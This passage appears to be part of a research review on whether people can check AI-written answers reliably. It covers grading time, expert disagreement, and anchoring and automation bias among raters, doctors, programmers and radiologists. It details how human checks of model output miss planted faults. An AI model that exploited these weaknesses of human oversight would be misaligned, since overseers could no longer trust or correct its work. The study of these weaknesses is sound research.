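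*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows how long a thorough check can take when there is no time limit. Mathematicians, most with advanced degrees, marked every step of 200 solutions that language models had written to olympiad-level problems. Even with the official solutions in front of them, they took more than 500 hours, or about two and a half hours per solution, over a first marking and three rounds of review. Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad get an average of 90 minutes to solve each problem. Checking is still easier in the sense that most people couldn't solve one of these problems in any amount of time, but it is slow and requires expertise.

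The markers also couldn't safely stop early, because solutions tended to start well and go wrong after a few steps. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were right throughout. The markers were experts grading real model answers, as in training, but their grades were used in a test for automatic checkers.

Scheurer and colleagues' contractors took nearly as long to criticise even a two-sentence summary as to write one. Grading saves the most time when the rater doesn't have to say what is wrong.

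### How accurately people check

School arithmetic should be easy for people to check. For *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) recruited 129 undergraduates at two American universities and analysed results from 125. All had taken at least one mathematics course beyond high school. With no time limit, each student read ten worked solutions to grade-school word problems, said whether each was correct and, if not, named the faulty step. Nine of the ten solutions contained a planted error, such as a slip in calculation or a missing step.

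Students who read the solutions as ordinary text spent about 65 seconds on each, judged 73.5% of them correctly, and identified the faulty step 66.1% of the time. Presenting the steps as an interactive diagram raised the share judged correctly to 85.6% and the rate of finding the faulty step to 85.2%. The students could presumably have solved the problems themselves, yet they misjudged about one in four of the plain-text solutions.

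The accuracy figures are easy to misread, because a student who marked every solution "incorrect" would have scored 90%. In their tests of models, Davidson and colleagues subtract the score a checker would get by always giving the more likely verdict. If we do the same here, even the best group of students scores below zero. This is somewhat unfair to the students, who apparently didn't know that nine in ten solutions were wrong. Finding the faulty step is the better measure, because marking everything "incorrect" doesn't help with it. Zhou and colleagues also report the same test statistic, to two decimal places, for accuracy, for finding the step and for time taken. At least two of these are probably copying errors, but the separate comparisons between interfaces still favour the diagram on both accuracy measures.

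Checking one solution for correctness is similar to scoring a model's answer, but the participants were student volunteers rather than paid raters, and the errors were planted. Raters may do better with practice and pay, though they may do worse on a long answer about a subject such as tax law.

Leike mentions a related result from OpenAI, in which people found 50% more flaws when a model pointed out possible ones. He took this as good news for assisted grading but wondered whether the company's labellers "aren't actually that careful". The result also implies that people found at most two-thirds of the flaws without help.

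A rater who knows when she can't judge an item can skip it or ask for help, so overconfidence matters as well as error. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German technical institute three times over six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Each survey included four mathematical problems, from a simple percentage to an optimisation problem with constraints. Participants could use ChatGPT. The share of correct answers fell from 95.2% on the easiest problem to 81.0%, 66.7% and 47.8% on the harder ones. On the hardest, about 82% of participants believed their solution was right, 34.6 percentage points more than the share who were right.

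The gap is striking, but the evidence for it is weak. The final figure is consistent with 11 correct answers out of 23, and there was no control group. Only participants who had used ChatGPT were asked the question about belief, so the two figures may come from partly different people. Hümmer and colleagues asked participants whether they could prove their answers correct, and about two-thirds thought they could, but they never tested whether anyone could check an answer. The participants were solving problems with a chatbot's help, not grading its answers, so the study is better evidence about confidence than about checking. Osano cites older research that points the same way, in which students' confidence that they had understood technical material correlated only weakly with how well they had understood it.

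### How far experts agree about quality

Arithmetic has right answers, so the work Leike hoped to hand over to AI is a better test of his argument. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how far experts agree about such work. Ten AI safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience judged 135 research proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in response to 45 questions. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

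Before the discussions, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a researcher from the other pair agreed 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Confidence predicted agreement poorly, with rates of 56% for judgments the researchers called weak, 49% for medium and 59% for strong. After the discussions, overall agreement fell to 49%. Agreement rose to 68% for strong judgments, but these made up fewer than a fifth of the total.

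Baig and colleagues wanted a benchmark, a fixed test for models, so they kept only pairs where one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with the label on these 92 pairs 77% of the time. That estimate usually combines scores from two people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. It makes sense to build a test from clear cases, but for an ordinary pair of proposals the relevant figure is closer to 53%.

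Leike had suggested a similar test, writing that a failure of reviewers to agree above chance should count as evidence against alignment research being easy to automate. The raw result comes close to meeting this condition, but there are two good objections to treating it as such evidence. First, Leike was discussing finished papers, which, unlike proposals, have results to inspect. Second, the proposals all came from one model and had survived several rounds of selection, so many may have been about equally good, and even excellent judges often disagree about near-ties. Raters in RLHF often face the same difficulty, because they compare two answers from the same model or from close variants of it.

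The recorded discussions help explain the disagreements. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More time or better-matched expertise would fix many of these. But 23% came from different expectations about what would happen, such as how widely a technique would work, and 21% from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Somebody has to run the experiment to settle what will happen. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, was too little for the researchers to form a considered opinion. The criticism is fair, though more time would do less to resolve differences in values.

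This exercise resembles grading model answers for training, since experts scored model-written text and their scores became preference labels. It measures agreement rather than accuracy, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which were good. *InsightPro* (2026) reports a similar exercise in which three experts scored 72 machine-generated research ideas. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.57, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They agreed least on soundness, the criterion closest to correctness.

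### Models as checkers

Results about models show whether the argument for grading also holds when a model does the grading, though they don't measure how well people judge. Davidson and colleagues taught invented facts to eight open models. The models consistently learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it, which fits the analogy with recognition. After the researchers replaced a fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer when asked but often still confirmed the old one too. A model that can recognise the right answer may therefore also accept a wrong one.

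In Pandit and colleagues' test of 29 models on the olympiad solutions, GPT-5 did best, with 86.5% accuracy when correct and incorrect steps counted equally. Weaker models marked nearly every step as correct. On research proposals, the best model in the *TASTE* paper, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, and the others performed at about chance. The results in *InsightPro* are more favourable. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated at 0.59 with the experts' scores, about as well as the experts' scores correlated with one another, except on soundness, where the model did worse than the experts.

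### When editing costs more than writing

Correcting a draft lies between grading and writing. It may not save time, even though part of the writing is already done. Shryock (2026), in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, reported that a Dartmouth College analysis of 146,000 real conversations between patients and clinicians found that AI drafts "often create more editing work than they save."

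*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) doesn't itself show this. It used nearly all of those conversations as training data, and its test sets contained between 100 and 300 messages each. A clinician wrote a reply without seeing any draft, and a small language model estimated how much of a machine's draft would have to change to match it. The model agreed with human annotators 96% of the time. No clinician edited a draft, and nobody measured time.

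The judge measured recall, the share of the clinician's reply that the draft contains, and precision, the share of the draft that the clinician could keep. On one test set, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a recall of 0.43 and a precision of 0.20, so its drafts contained less than half of what the clinician wanted to say, and four-fifths of their content was surplus. Combining the two measures, Seegmiller and colleagues estimate that the best models would cut a clinician's edits by 25–26%.

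A rough calculation shows when a draft like this saves time. Suppose that writing a sentence takes time w, that reading and judging a sentence of the draft takes time c, and that the finished reply has R sentences. With recall r and precision p, the draft supplies rR useful sentences and is rR/p sentences long. Editing beats writing from scratch when

c·rR/p + w(1 − r)R < wR, which simplifies to c/w < p

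Recall does not affect whether editing saves time, but the share of the draft worth keeping does. At a precision of 0.20, editing saves time if judging a sentence takes less than a fifth as long as writing one. Skimming is probably that fast, but checking every clinical statement against the patient's record may not be. Small models without special training or prompting had a precision of only 0.07 on another test set, so judging would have to be about fourteen times as fast as writing.

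The calculation assumes that clinicians want exactly the reply they would have written, which may not be true. When Seegmiller and colleagues used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the estimated saving was only 24%, slightly less than with the best models. It is more plausible that many different replies are acceptable, and that the measure overstates how much editing a draft needs, than that doctors would have to rewrite most of each other's good messages. Seegmiller and colleagues cite several earlier studies of clinicians actually using drafts, which they say found little time saved.

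Some differences were more serious than wording. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, whereas models with no special training or prompting did so in 2%. Those models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% for clinicians. An editor who only tidies the assessment may never ask about symptoms, which should have come first.

Editing a message to a patient is most like the work of contractors who correct model answers. It is weaker evidence about choosing between two answers, since a rater can reject a bad answer without repairing it.

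### Whether graders keep their skill

If judging hard answers takes the skill to write them, a developer needs raters with that skill, which people normally acquire by doing the work. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation erodes the skills needed to supervise it. Automating the routine parts of a job leaves a person to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. But someone who no longer does the routine work gets out of practice, and monitoring depends on the same skills. Better automation therefore leaves the person less prepared for a failure. Osano applies Bainbridge's argument to mathematics and cites later research on aviation, medicine and process control that supports it.

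An experienced writer who moves to grading may get rusty in this way, while a recruit who starts as a grader may never learn to write good answers. In the experiment that Osano cites, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand secondary-school mathematics students different kinds of help during practice. Those with unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor did better while they had it, then did worse on an exam without it than students who had never used it. A version that gave hints and withheld answers did not cause this harm. The field experiment was large and its result clear, but it covered a short period and tested how well teenagers solve problems, which is very different from how well paid adults grade answers.

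Calculators are a counterexample. Teachers feared that pupils would lose their mathematical ability, but on the whole they didn't. Osano attributes this to pupils having learned the basics first and still having to set up the problem themselves, since a calculator could do only the arithmetic. A language model will attempt the whole task. The explanation is reasonable, but it was offered after the outcome was known, and Osano leaves open whether people must do the work themselves before they can judge it.

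Grading might teach raters something. Students learn from finished solutions if they explain the steps to themselves and then attempt problems of their own. Raters do part of this when they have to write out why an answer fails, but not when they only click on A or B. Doctors and lawyers who grade as a second job may also keep their skills through their main job, unless that job now also consists of approving drafts.

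## Anchoring: how a model's suggestion shifts human answers

People's judgments shift towards a value or answer they have already seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring. It can sway even raters who know enough to judge an answer.

### The wheel of fortune

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) reports the classic demonstration of anchoring. An experimenter spun a wheel of fortune to get a number between 0 and 100, then asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and what they thought the percentage was. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. The numbers had nothing to do with the question, yet a 55-point difference between them shifted the median estimate by 20 points, or about 36% of that difference. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the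 effect.

Tversky and Kahneman attribute anchoring to insufficient adjustment. People start from the anchor, move towards a more plausible value and stop too soon. They can also anchor on a number they produced themselves. High school students who had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median of 2,250, while others who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The right answer is 40,320. Both groups had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards too little. Similarly, a rater who reads an answer recommending 80 chest compressions a minute, and vaguely remembers a higher figure, might settle for 90, although guidelines call for 100 to 120.

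The main alternative is selective recall, which psychologists call selective accessibility. *Anchoring Revisited* gives the example of asking people whether Germany's average annual temperature is above or below 20°C. They test the idea that it is 20°C and think of evidence that fits, perhaps warm summer days. That evidence is still on their minds when they make their own estimate. By this account, a rater who asks herself whether an answer is right will mostly recall facts that support it. *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect* (Bahník and Strack, 2016) adds that the anchor should make no difference if she would have thought of the same facts anyway.

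Each explanation has some evidence against it. Some studies looked for adjustment in experiments like the wheel of fortune and found no sign of it, according to *Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli*. Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result*, could not reproduce an important finding supporting selective recall. A simpler possibility is that people assume an experimenter wouldn't mention a number unless it was close to the truth. A few experiments that made the randomness obvious, for example by rolling a die, found no anchoring. But the effect is better established than any explanation of it, since it appeared in other experiments even when people had been told to ignore the anchor.

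### What can anchor a rater

A model can anchor a person with a suggested grade, a draft to edit, or the answer she is grading. A suggested grade, such as a score already filled in, is a verdict she could have reached on her own. A draft can anchor people who have to deliver text, such as contractors who correct model answers.

Researchers can measure how much a suggested grade or a draft influences people by withholding it from a control group, but they can't withhold the answer being graded. To measure that answer's influence, they could ask some raters to list what a good answer needs before reading it, and others to do so afterwards. The experiments on AI suggestions described here did not do this, so they are only indirect evidence about how the answer itself anchors raters.

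That anchor probably does the least damage when a rater only compares two answers. If both recommend 80 compressions a minute, any pull towards 80 affects her view of both and leaves her choice unchanged. The anchor matters more if she has to score a single answer, write a criticism, or draw up a rubric after reading the model's attempt.

### Suggested labels

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested the effect of suggested labels in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers and more than 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic. Workers marked which of 20 themes, such as "mistrust or skepticism", each excerpt contained. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

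A control group saw only the excerpts. The other workers also saw the themes GPT-4 had chosen, in one of three formats: a line of text headed "Suggested tags", the same line with a note that the tags came from AI, or choices already highlighted on the form. These workers could reject the suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues measured overlap, the share of GPT-4's labels that the workers also gave.

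| Workers who had to agree on a label | Overlap without suggestions | Overlap with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Even in the format with the weakest effect, the majority's overlap with GPT-4 doubled. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent this. Agreement among all five workers was highest, at 38%, when the suggestions were already highlighted in the form. That extra agreement is poor evidence of quality, because five people who see the same suggestion provide less evidence than five independent raters.

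The suggestions also made GPT-4 look better than it had before. Researchers commonly test a model by treating the majority's labels as the truth and calculating an F1 score, which combines precision (P, here the share of the model's labels that people also gave) and recall (R, the share of people's labels that the model also gave):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

GPT-4's average F1, a score that combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect match, was .47 against the control group's labels and .79 against the labels of workers who had read its suggestions as text. GPT-4's own labels were the same in both calculations. Testing the model against the assisted labels would therefore make it look much more accurate to a developer than testing it against the unassisted ones.

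F1 scores rose most on some of the themes where people and GPT-4 had disagreed. The score for health education by community organisations went from .20 to .76, while the score for discussion of the post-pandemic future, where people and GPT-4 already agreed, stayed at .81. The suggestions could also have changed what a health department learned from the conversations. Unassisted workers found people basing vaccine decisions on data in 4 excerpts, making it the rarest personal motive. Workers who saw suggestions as text found it in 19 excerpts, making it tied for second most common.

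Workers averaged between 66 and 79 seconds per excerpt with GPT-4's suggestions, compared with 54 seconds without them. They spent some of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were, so the suggestions themselves may not have slowed anyone down. Workers with suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they did no better on questions that tested their understanding.

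The effect was not specific to GPT-4. Suggestions from Llama 3.1 raised majority overlap to 65% and Llama's own F1 from .44 to .79.

It is harder to say whether the assisted labels were worse, because the themes are open to interpretation and there is no answer key. The unassisted workers may also have overlooked some themes. GPT-4's labels matched Llama's better than the control group's, with an F1 of .62. Both models may have noticed themes that people missed, or they may both interpret the themes in a way that people don't.

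These workers were labelling human conversations, not grading model answers, but their task resembles checking an answer against a rubric because both involve going down a list and marking what applies. A person who reviews an automatic rubric grader's ticks is in much the same position as a worker whose form arrives with the labels highlighted.

*AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024) studies a task closer to grading for training, because raters judged text that a machine had produced. They marked errors in translations and scored them, and some started with errors that an AI had already marked. These raters agreed with one another much more, partly because they all began with the same marks. They were also slightly faster, taking 52 seconds per segment instead of 58. But they remained sensitive to the AI's mistakes, so they were not simply accepting its marks.

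### Drafts that doctors edited

In the best-known study of model-written drafts, *The effect of using a large language model*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) asked six radiation oncologists in Boston to answer messages from invented patients. The doctors first wrote replies as they normally would, then edited GPT-4's drafts until they were fit to send. Their own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160.

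Physicians sorted the content of all the replies into ten categories, such as patient education and instructions to come in for an examination. The edited replies differed from the ones doctors had written themselves (p < 0.0001), but not detectably from GPT-4's drafts (p = 0.81). This doesn't prove that the edited replies and the drafts had the same content, but the edited replies were much closer to the drafts than to what doctors wrote unaided. Agreement between doctors on clinical content also rose from 0.10 when they wrote unaided to 0.52 when they edited drafts, where 1 is perfect agreement.

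Some of this shift may have occurred because the drafts saved doctors effort rather than because they changed doctors' minds. A busy doctor who types 34 words may be glad to send more advice if it is already written. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, suggests that doctors kept the educational material because they found it valuable.

Effort is a weaker explanation for why doctors would not add what the drafts left out. GPT-4 was less likely than the doctors to tell patients to come in, urgently or otherwise, and such an instruction takes only a few words to add. In 11 of 156 assessments (7.1%), the doctors judged that sending the draft unedited risked severe harm, mostly because it misjudged or failed to convey how urgent the problem was. If the edited replies kept the drafts' balance of content, as the overall comparison suggests, some doctors gave less direct instructions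 than they would have given alone.

The doctors did not know who had written the drafts, and in 31% of cases they thought a GPT-4 draft was written by a human. The drafts' influence therefore can't come only from trust in AI. However, the study was small. The doctors also always wrote before they edited, so practice or tiredness could have contributed to the difference.

Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, found something similar among nine eye doctors in India, who answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. When given drafts they could edit directly, the doctors changed only 34 of the 144. One doctor left in advice to wait a week before a "head bath", although he would have said two weeks, because the draft was "not completely wrong". As insufficient adjustment predicts, he accepted a tolerable value instead of changing it to the one he would have chosen.

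Although the drafts made the doctors less independent, other doctors who didn't know how each answer had been produced rated the edited answers as more accurate, complete and safe than the ones written from scratch. They rated fourteen of the answers written from scratch as harmful, compared with seven of the edited ones. This may be partly because the doctors wrote only about 90 characters on average when they started from a blank box.

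Both experiments involved correcting text, not choosing between two answers, and they may overstate how readily doctors accept drafts at work. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live hospital pilots used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those before sending them.

### A trial that found no change in doctors' notes

A much larger study found no sign of anchoring. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, ran a randomised trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Two-thirds of the patients first talked to a chatbot, which asked about their symptoms and wrote a report that included possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The specialist read this report before the consultation and wrote a separate clinical note.

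Tao and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether a note came from a consultation with a chatbot report. Its F1 score was 0.57, no better than chance (p = 0.81). They also found no significant difference in the patient histories, the physical examinations, or the number of diagnoses, tests and treatments. They call this "compelling evidence against the direct adoption of LLM-generated content".

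That conclusion is too strong, because comparing whole groups of notes can rule out a large change in how doctors practise but not anchoring on individual patients. If the chatbot suggests asthma for some patients and bronchitis for others, about as often as doctors diagnose them on their own, doctors could copy every suggestion without changing the overall mix of diagnoses, even if some patients got the wrong one.

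The chatbot's report and the doctor's note for the same case agreed 66% of the time on history, 67% on diagnosis and 71% on tests. They disagreed in at most 5.7% of cases, and in the rest the doctor had left that part of the note blank. When doctors did write something, it matched the report more than 90% of the time. This doesn't prove anchoring, because the control patients had no chatbot reports, so there is no measure of how often doctors would have agreed with a report they hadn't seen.

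The trial shows that experts can read a machine's opinion without it visibly changing what they write, but its conditions favoured independence. Doctors read the report for about 15 seconds on the patient's phone, which was meant to prevent copying, then spoke to the patient and wrote their own notes. The Boston oncologists, by contrast, had GPT-4's full text in front of them and no patient to examine. The trial also resembles grading less than the studies of drafts do, because the specialists never had to judge or correct the report's text.

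### Learning from a suggestion

Moving towards a suggestion is reasonable if the source is often right. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), an annotation project that shows people a model's labels only after they have made their own, found that the model caught some things the annotators had missed. Annotators who change a label after noticing such an omission are learning from the suggestion.

How far a rater should move depends on how accurate she and the suggestion are. Suppose she would give a score of x on her own, the suggestion is s, and her final score is

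(1 − w)x + ws

where w is the weight she gives the suggestion. If her errors and the suggestion's are independent and average out to zero, the most accurate weight is

w = E₁ / (E₁ + E₂)

where E₁ is her average squared error and E₂ is the suggestion's. A suggestion as accurate as she is deserves a weight of one half. The wheel of fortune deserved zero and got about 0.36. The pull is reasonable learning up to the best weight and a bias beyond it.

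A weight that is right for one rater can still be wrong for a panel. Let both average squared errors be 1 and the weight be one half. A single rater's error falls from 1 to 0.5, a clear improvement. If five raters err independently, the average of their unaided scores has an error of 0.2. If all five see the same suggestion, the error becomes

0.25/5 + 0.25 = 0.3

Although each rater has acted sensibly, the panel is less accurate than it would have been without the suggestion. The 0.25 that comes from the suggestion is an error all the raters share, so averaging their scores doesn't reduce it. In this example, the suggestion helps panels of one or two raters, makes no difference to panels of three, and harms larger ones. The developer already has the suggestion and could combine it with the raters' independent scores afterwards.

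Real suggestions don't come with known error rates, so researchers need another way to tell whether people are learning from a suggestion or being biased by it. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) compared suggestions from two equally accurate sources. Trained students at MIT labelled the grammar of 360 sentences, either from scratch or by correcting the output of one of two parsers, programs that analyse grammar. Both parsers scored about 82% against the labels made from scratch. When students corrected a parser's output, their labels shifted towards that parser. Each parser scored 88–89% against the corrected version of its own output, while the other scored 84–85%.

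Another student then ranked the competing labels without knowing where they came from. When a student had approved a label that came from only one parser and differed from the label made from scratch, the judges preferred the label made from scratch 74–85% of the time. When both parsers had given the approved label, that figure fell to 52–58%. Accepting labels that both parsers agreed on therefore did little harm and may have reflected learning. But students also approved many inferior labels that only one parser had suggested, even though they had to delete a symbol on each line to approve it, a precaution against approving by default.

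Deliberately wrong suggestions give a cleaner test of anchoring, because moving towards a wrong answer cannot improve accuracy. The effect is the difference between how often people give the wrong answer after seeing it suggested and how often a comparison group gives it without seeing any suggestion. The comparison group is necessary because some people would have made the same mistake unaided.

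A sensible person will sometimes follow a wrong suggestion from a source that is usually right, so the experiment needs correct suggestions too. If people get 70% of items right alone, 90% with correct suggestions and 65% with wrong ones, they are mostly telling good suggestions from bad. If they instead get 50% with wrong ones, both kinds of suggestion shift accuracy by 20 points, and the quality of a suggestion makes no difference to how far it moves people.

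In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) planted errors in greenhouse gas figures, supposedly extracted by AI from company reports, and asked 2,784 people to check them. Every group saw suggested figures, so the experiment can't measure the total effect of seeing one. Bonuses for accuracy made no consistent difference, as in the wheel of fortune experiment. But people accepted more wrong figures when they had to supply a correction for each error they flagged, so some of what looks like anchoring may be people avoiding extra work, which neither insufficient adjustment nor selective recall explains.

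## Automation bias: how often people approve wrong machine text

Someone who accepts a wrong figure to avoid typing a correction may simply not have checked it, rather than been anchored by it. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output in place of one's own checking. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that researchers first described this bias in aviation and later found it among doctors. An anchored rater still makes her own judgment, though the suggestion distorts it, while a rater with automation bias may never make one. The two are hard to tell apart from outside because either can lead a rater to approve the same mistake.

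Automation bias can lead a person to follow a machine's wrong advice or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Suppose a program highlights errors in model answers for raters. A rater makes the first mistake if she marks an answer down because the program highlighted a correct compression rate. She makes the second if she passes an answer with a wrong rate because the program highlighted nothing.

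False content and missing content are faults in the text being judged, not mistakes by the person judging it. When a checker flags nothing, a rater may overlook a wrong compression rate or the lack of any mention of a defibrillator. If a machine's draft should tell a patient to go to hospital but doesn't, a doctor who sends it has followed wrong advice, even though the draft's fault is missing content.

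### Where a check fails

To catch a fault, a person must decide to look, find evidence of it, interpret that evidence correctly and overrule the machine. Skitka and colleagues, quoted in *Black Box Warning*, argued that automated cues make people less likely to seek other information or to think through all the information they have. If so, automation can disrupt the first three steps.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, followed programmers through these steps. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each used an AI coding agent on six short tasks. On two of the tasks, the agent's code broke a requirement but passed the automatic tests that participants had to run before submitting it. Participants had been warned in the instructions that these tests covered only basic functions, but they failed to fix the hidden defect in 43 of 71 tasks (61%).

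In one task, the agent's code was meant to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

| What happened in the 43 failed checks | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Participant relied on the required tests alone | 6 |
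| Participant checked only in a general way, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Participant tested for a plausible fault, but not the real one | 5 |
| Participant's test exposed the defect, but the participant misread it | 5 |
| Participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

Participants looked beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 tasks. Most of the failures (28 of 43) were in finding evidence. The four failures in the last row were unsuccessful repairs, and a rater who only has to reject an answer would not need to repair it.

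Participants gave little sign of knowing when they had failed. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 failed tasks, and average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The 16 people who caught one defect and missed another rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on a five-point scale, on the one they caught. But these ratings were informative only when compared with the same person's usual rating, so a developer couldn't use them to pick out careless raters.

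Eye-tracking glasses didn't provide a reliable signal either. Across all the tasks, people's eyes came to rest less often per minute when they fixed the defect, but among the 16 people with one success and one failure, their eyes came to rest more often when they succeeded. Heart rate and breathing did not distinguish successes from failures. Successful tasks took longer, at 10.8 minutes on average compared with 5.8 for failed ones, but some of the extra time must have been spent on the repair rather than on checking.

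Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

After three tasks, participants learned which of their solutions had failed. Their success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, even though they were no more likely to run extra checks. They aimed their checks better and recognised more of what they found. A visible failure may also have made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, and 1 of 11 when a correct task had come in between. The 1 of 11 figure comes from only six people.

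Approving code is similar to giving a single answer a pass or fail, except that programmers can test code by running it, which a rater can't do with first aid advice. The 61% also depends on which defects the researchers planted. Participants fixed 8% of the defects in one task and 75% in another.

### Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors catch faults in AI-drafted replies to patients. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed and edited 18 drafts, four of which had a serious fault. One misspelled the name of a drug, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general information about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis,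 a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each fault, and only one doctor corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited.

Doctors who edited the drafts often missed the fault too. Seven to nine doctors sent each faulty draft unedited, while Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 left its fault in place. So between four and eight doctors edited each draft without correcting its serious fault. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live hospital pilots edit nearly every draft they use, but this is less reassuring given how often doctors edited a draft here and missed the fault.

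The results don't show whether false or missing content is easier to catch. Five doctors (25%) caught the missed ketoacidosis. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* gives an average miss rate of 66.6%, which implies that about seven doctors (35%) caught each of the other three faults. Two of those were false content and the third was another failure to recognise an emergency, so the two kinds of fault differ by about two doctors on one draft. The ketoacidosis draft also had both kinds of fault, because it treated the illness as a stomach virus and left out the urgent advice.

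All 20 doctors worked from drafts, so the experiment can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis on their own. It measures how often doctors let faulty text through, and automation bias may be only part of the reason they do. Ninety percent of the doctors said they trusted the drafts, and 75% called them safe.

Like the other studies of drafts, this one tested a task most similar to correcting model answers. A rater comparing two answers might notice that one lacks a warning if the other includes it.

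### False alarms and missed alarms

Evidence from radiology separates the two forms of automation bias more clearly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate breast X-rays on a standard scale of suspicion. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which helped make it credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

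| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The gaps in accuracy between correct and wrong suggestions probably overstate the harm from wrong ones, because they also include any help from correct ones. The radiologists did no unaided readings, so the two effects can't be separated.

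In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues had ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, look at the same images with and without an AI tool that marks suspicious regions. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives the results for 60 cases. When the tool failed to mark a cancer, the median share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it.

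False alarms did not harm readers' accuracy in this way. On healthy cases that the tool had wrongly marked, readers gave the all-clear 39% of the time, up from 21% without the tool. One likely reason is that a marked region is quick to inspect, while an unmarked cancer could be anywhere in the image. The tool also gave each region a suspicion score out of 100, and a low score may have reassured readers. On one healthy image where the highest score was 35, the number of readers who saw something suspicious fell from six to two.

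When the tool had missed a cancer, the readers' eyes came to rest 0.44 times a second, compared with 0.47 unaided. That change is small next to the drop in detection. The readers may have seen the cancer but misinterpreted it, though we can't tell from an average over the whole case whether they looked at the right spot.

Raters who use an automatic checker are in a similar position, as were the translation raters who started with errors an AI had marked. These results suggest that such raters should worry more about what the checker leaves unmarked. But the evidence comes from ten people looking at images, and unmarked errors may be easier to notice in text.

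People may respond similarly to wrong advice from other people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which incorrect advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

### Trials of faulty chatbot advice

Newer experiments use advice written by language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

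Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which group they came from. The group with sound advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The errors affected only half the cases, so if the groups did equally well on the other half, the loss on the affected cases was about 28 points.

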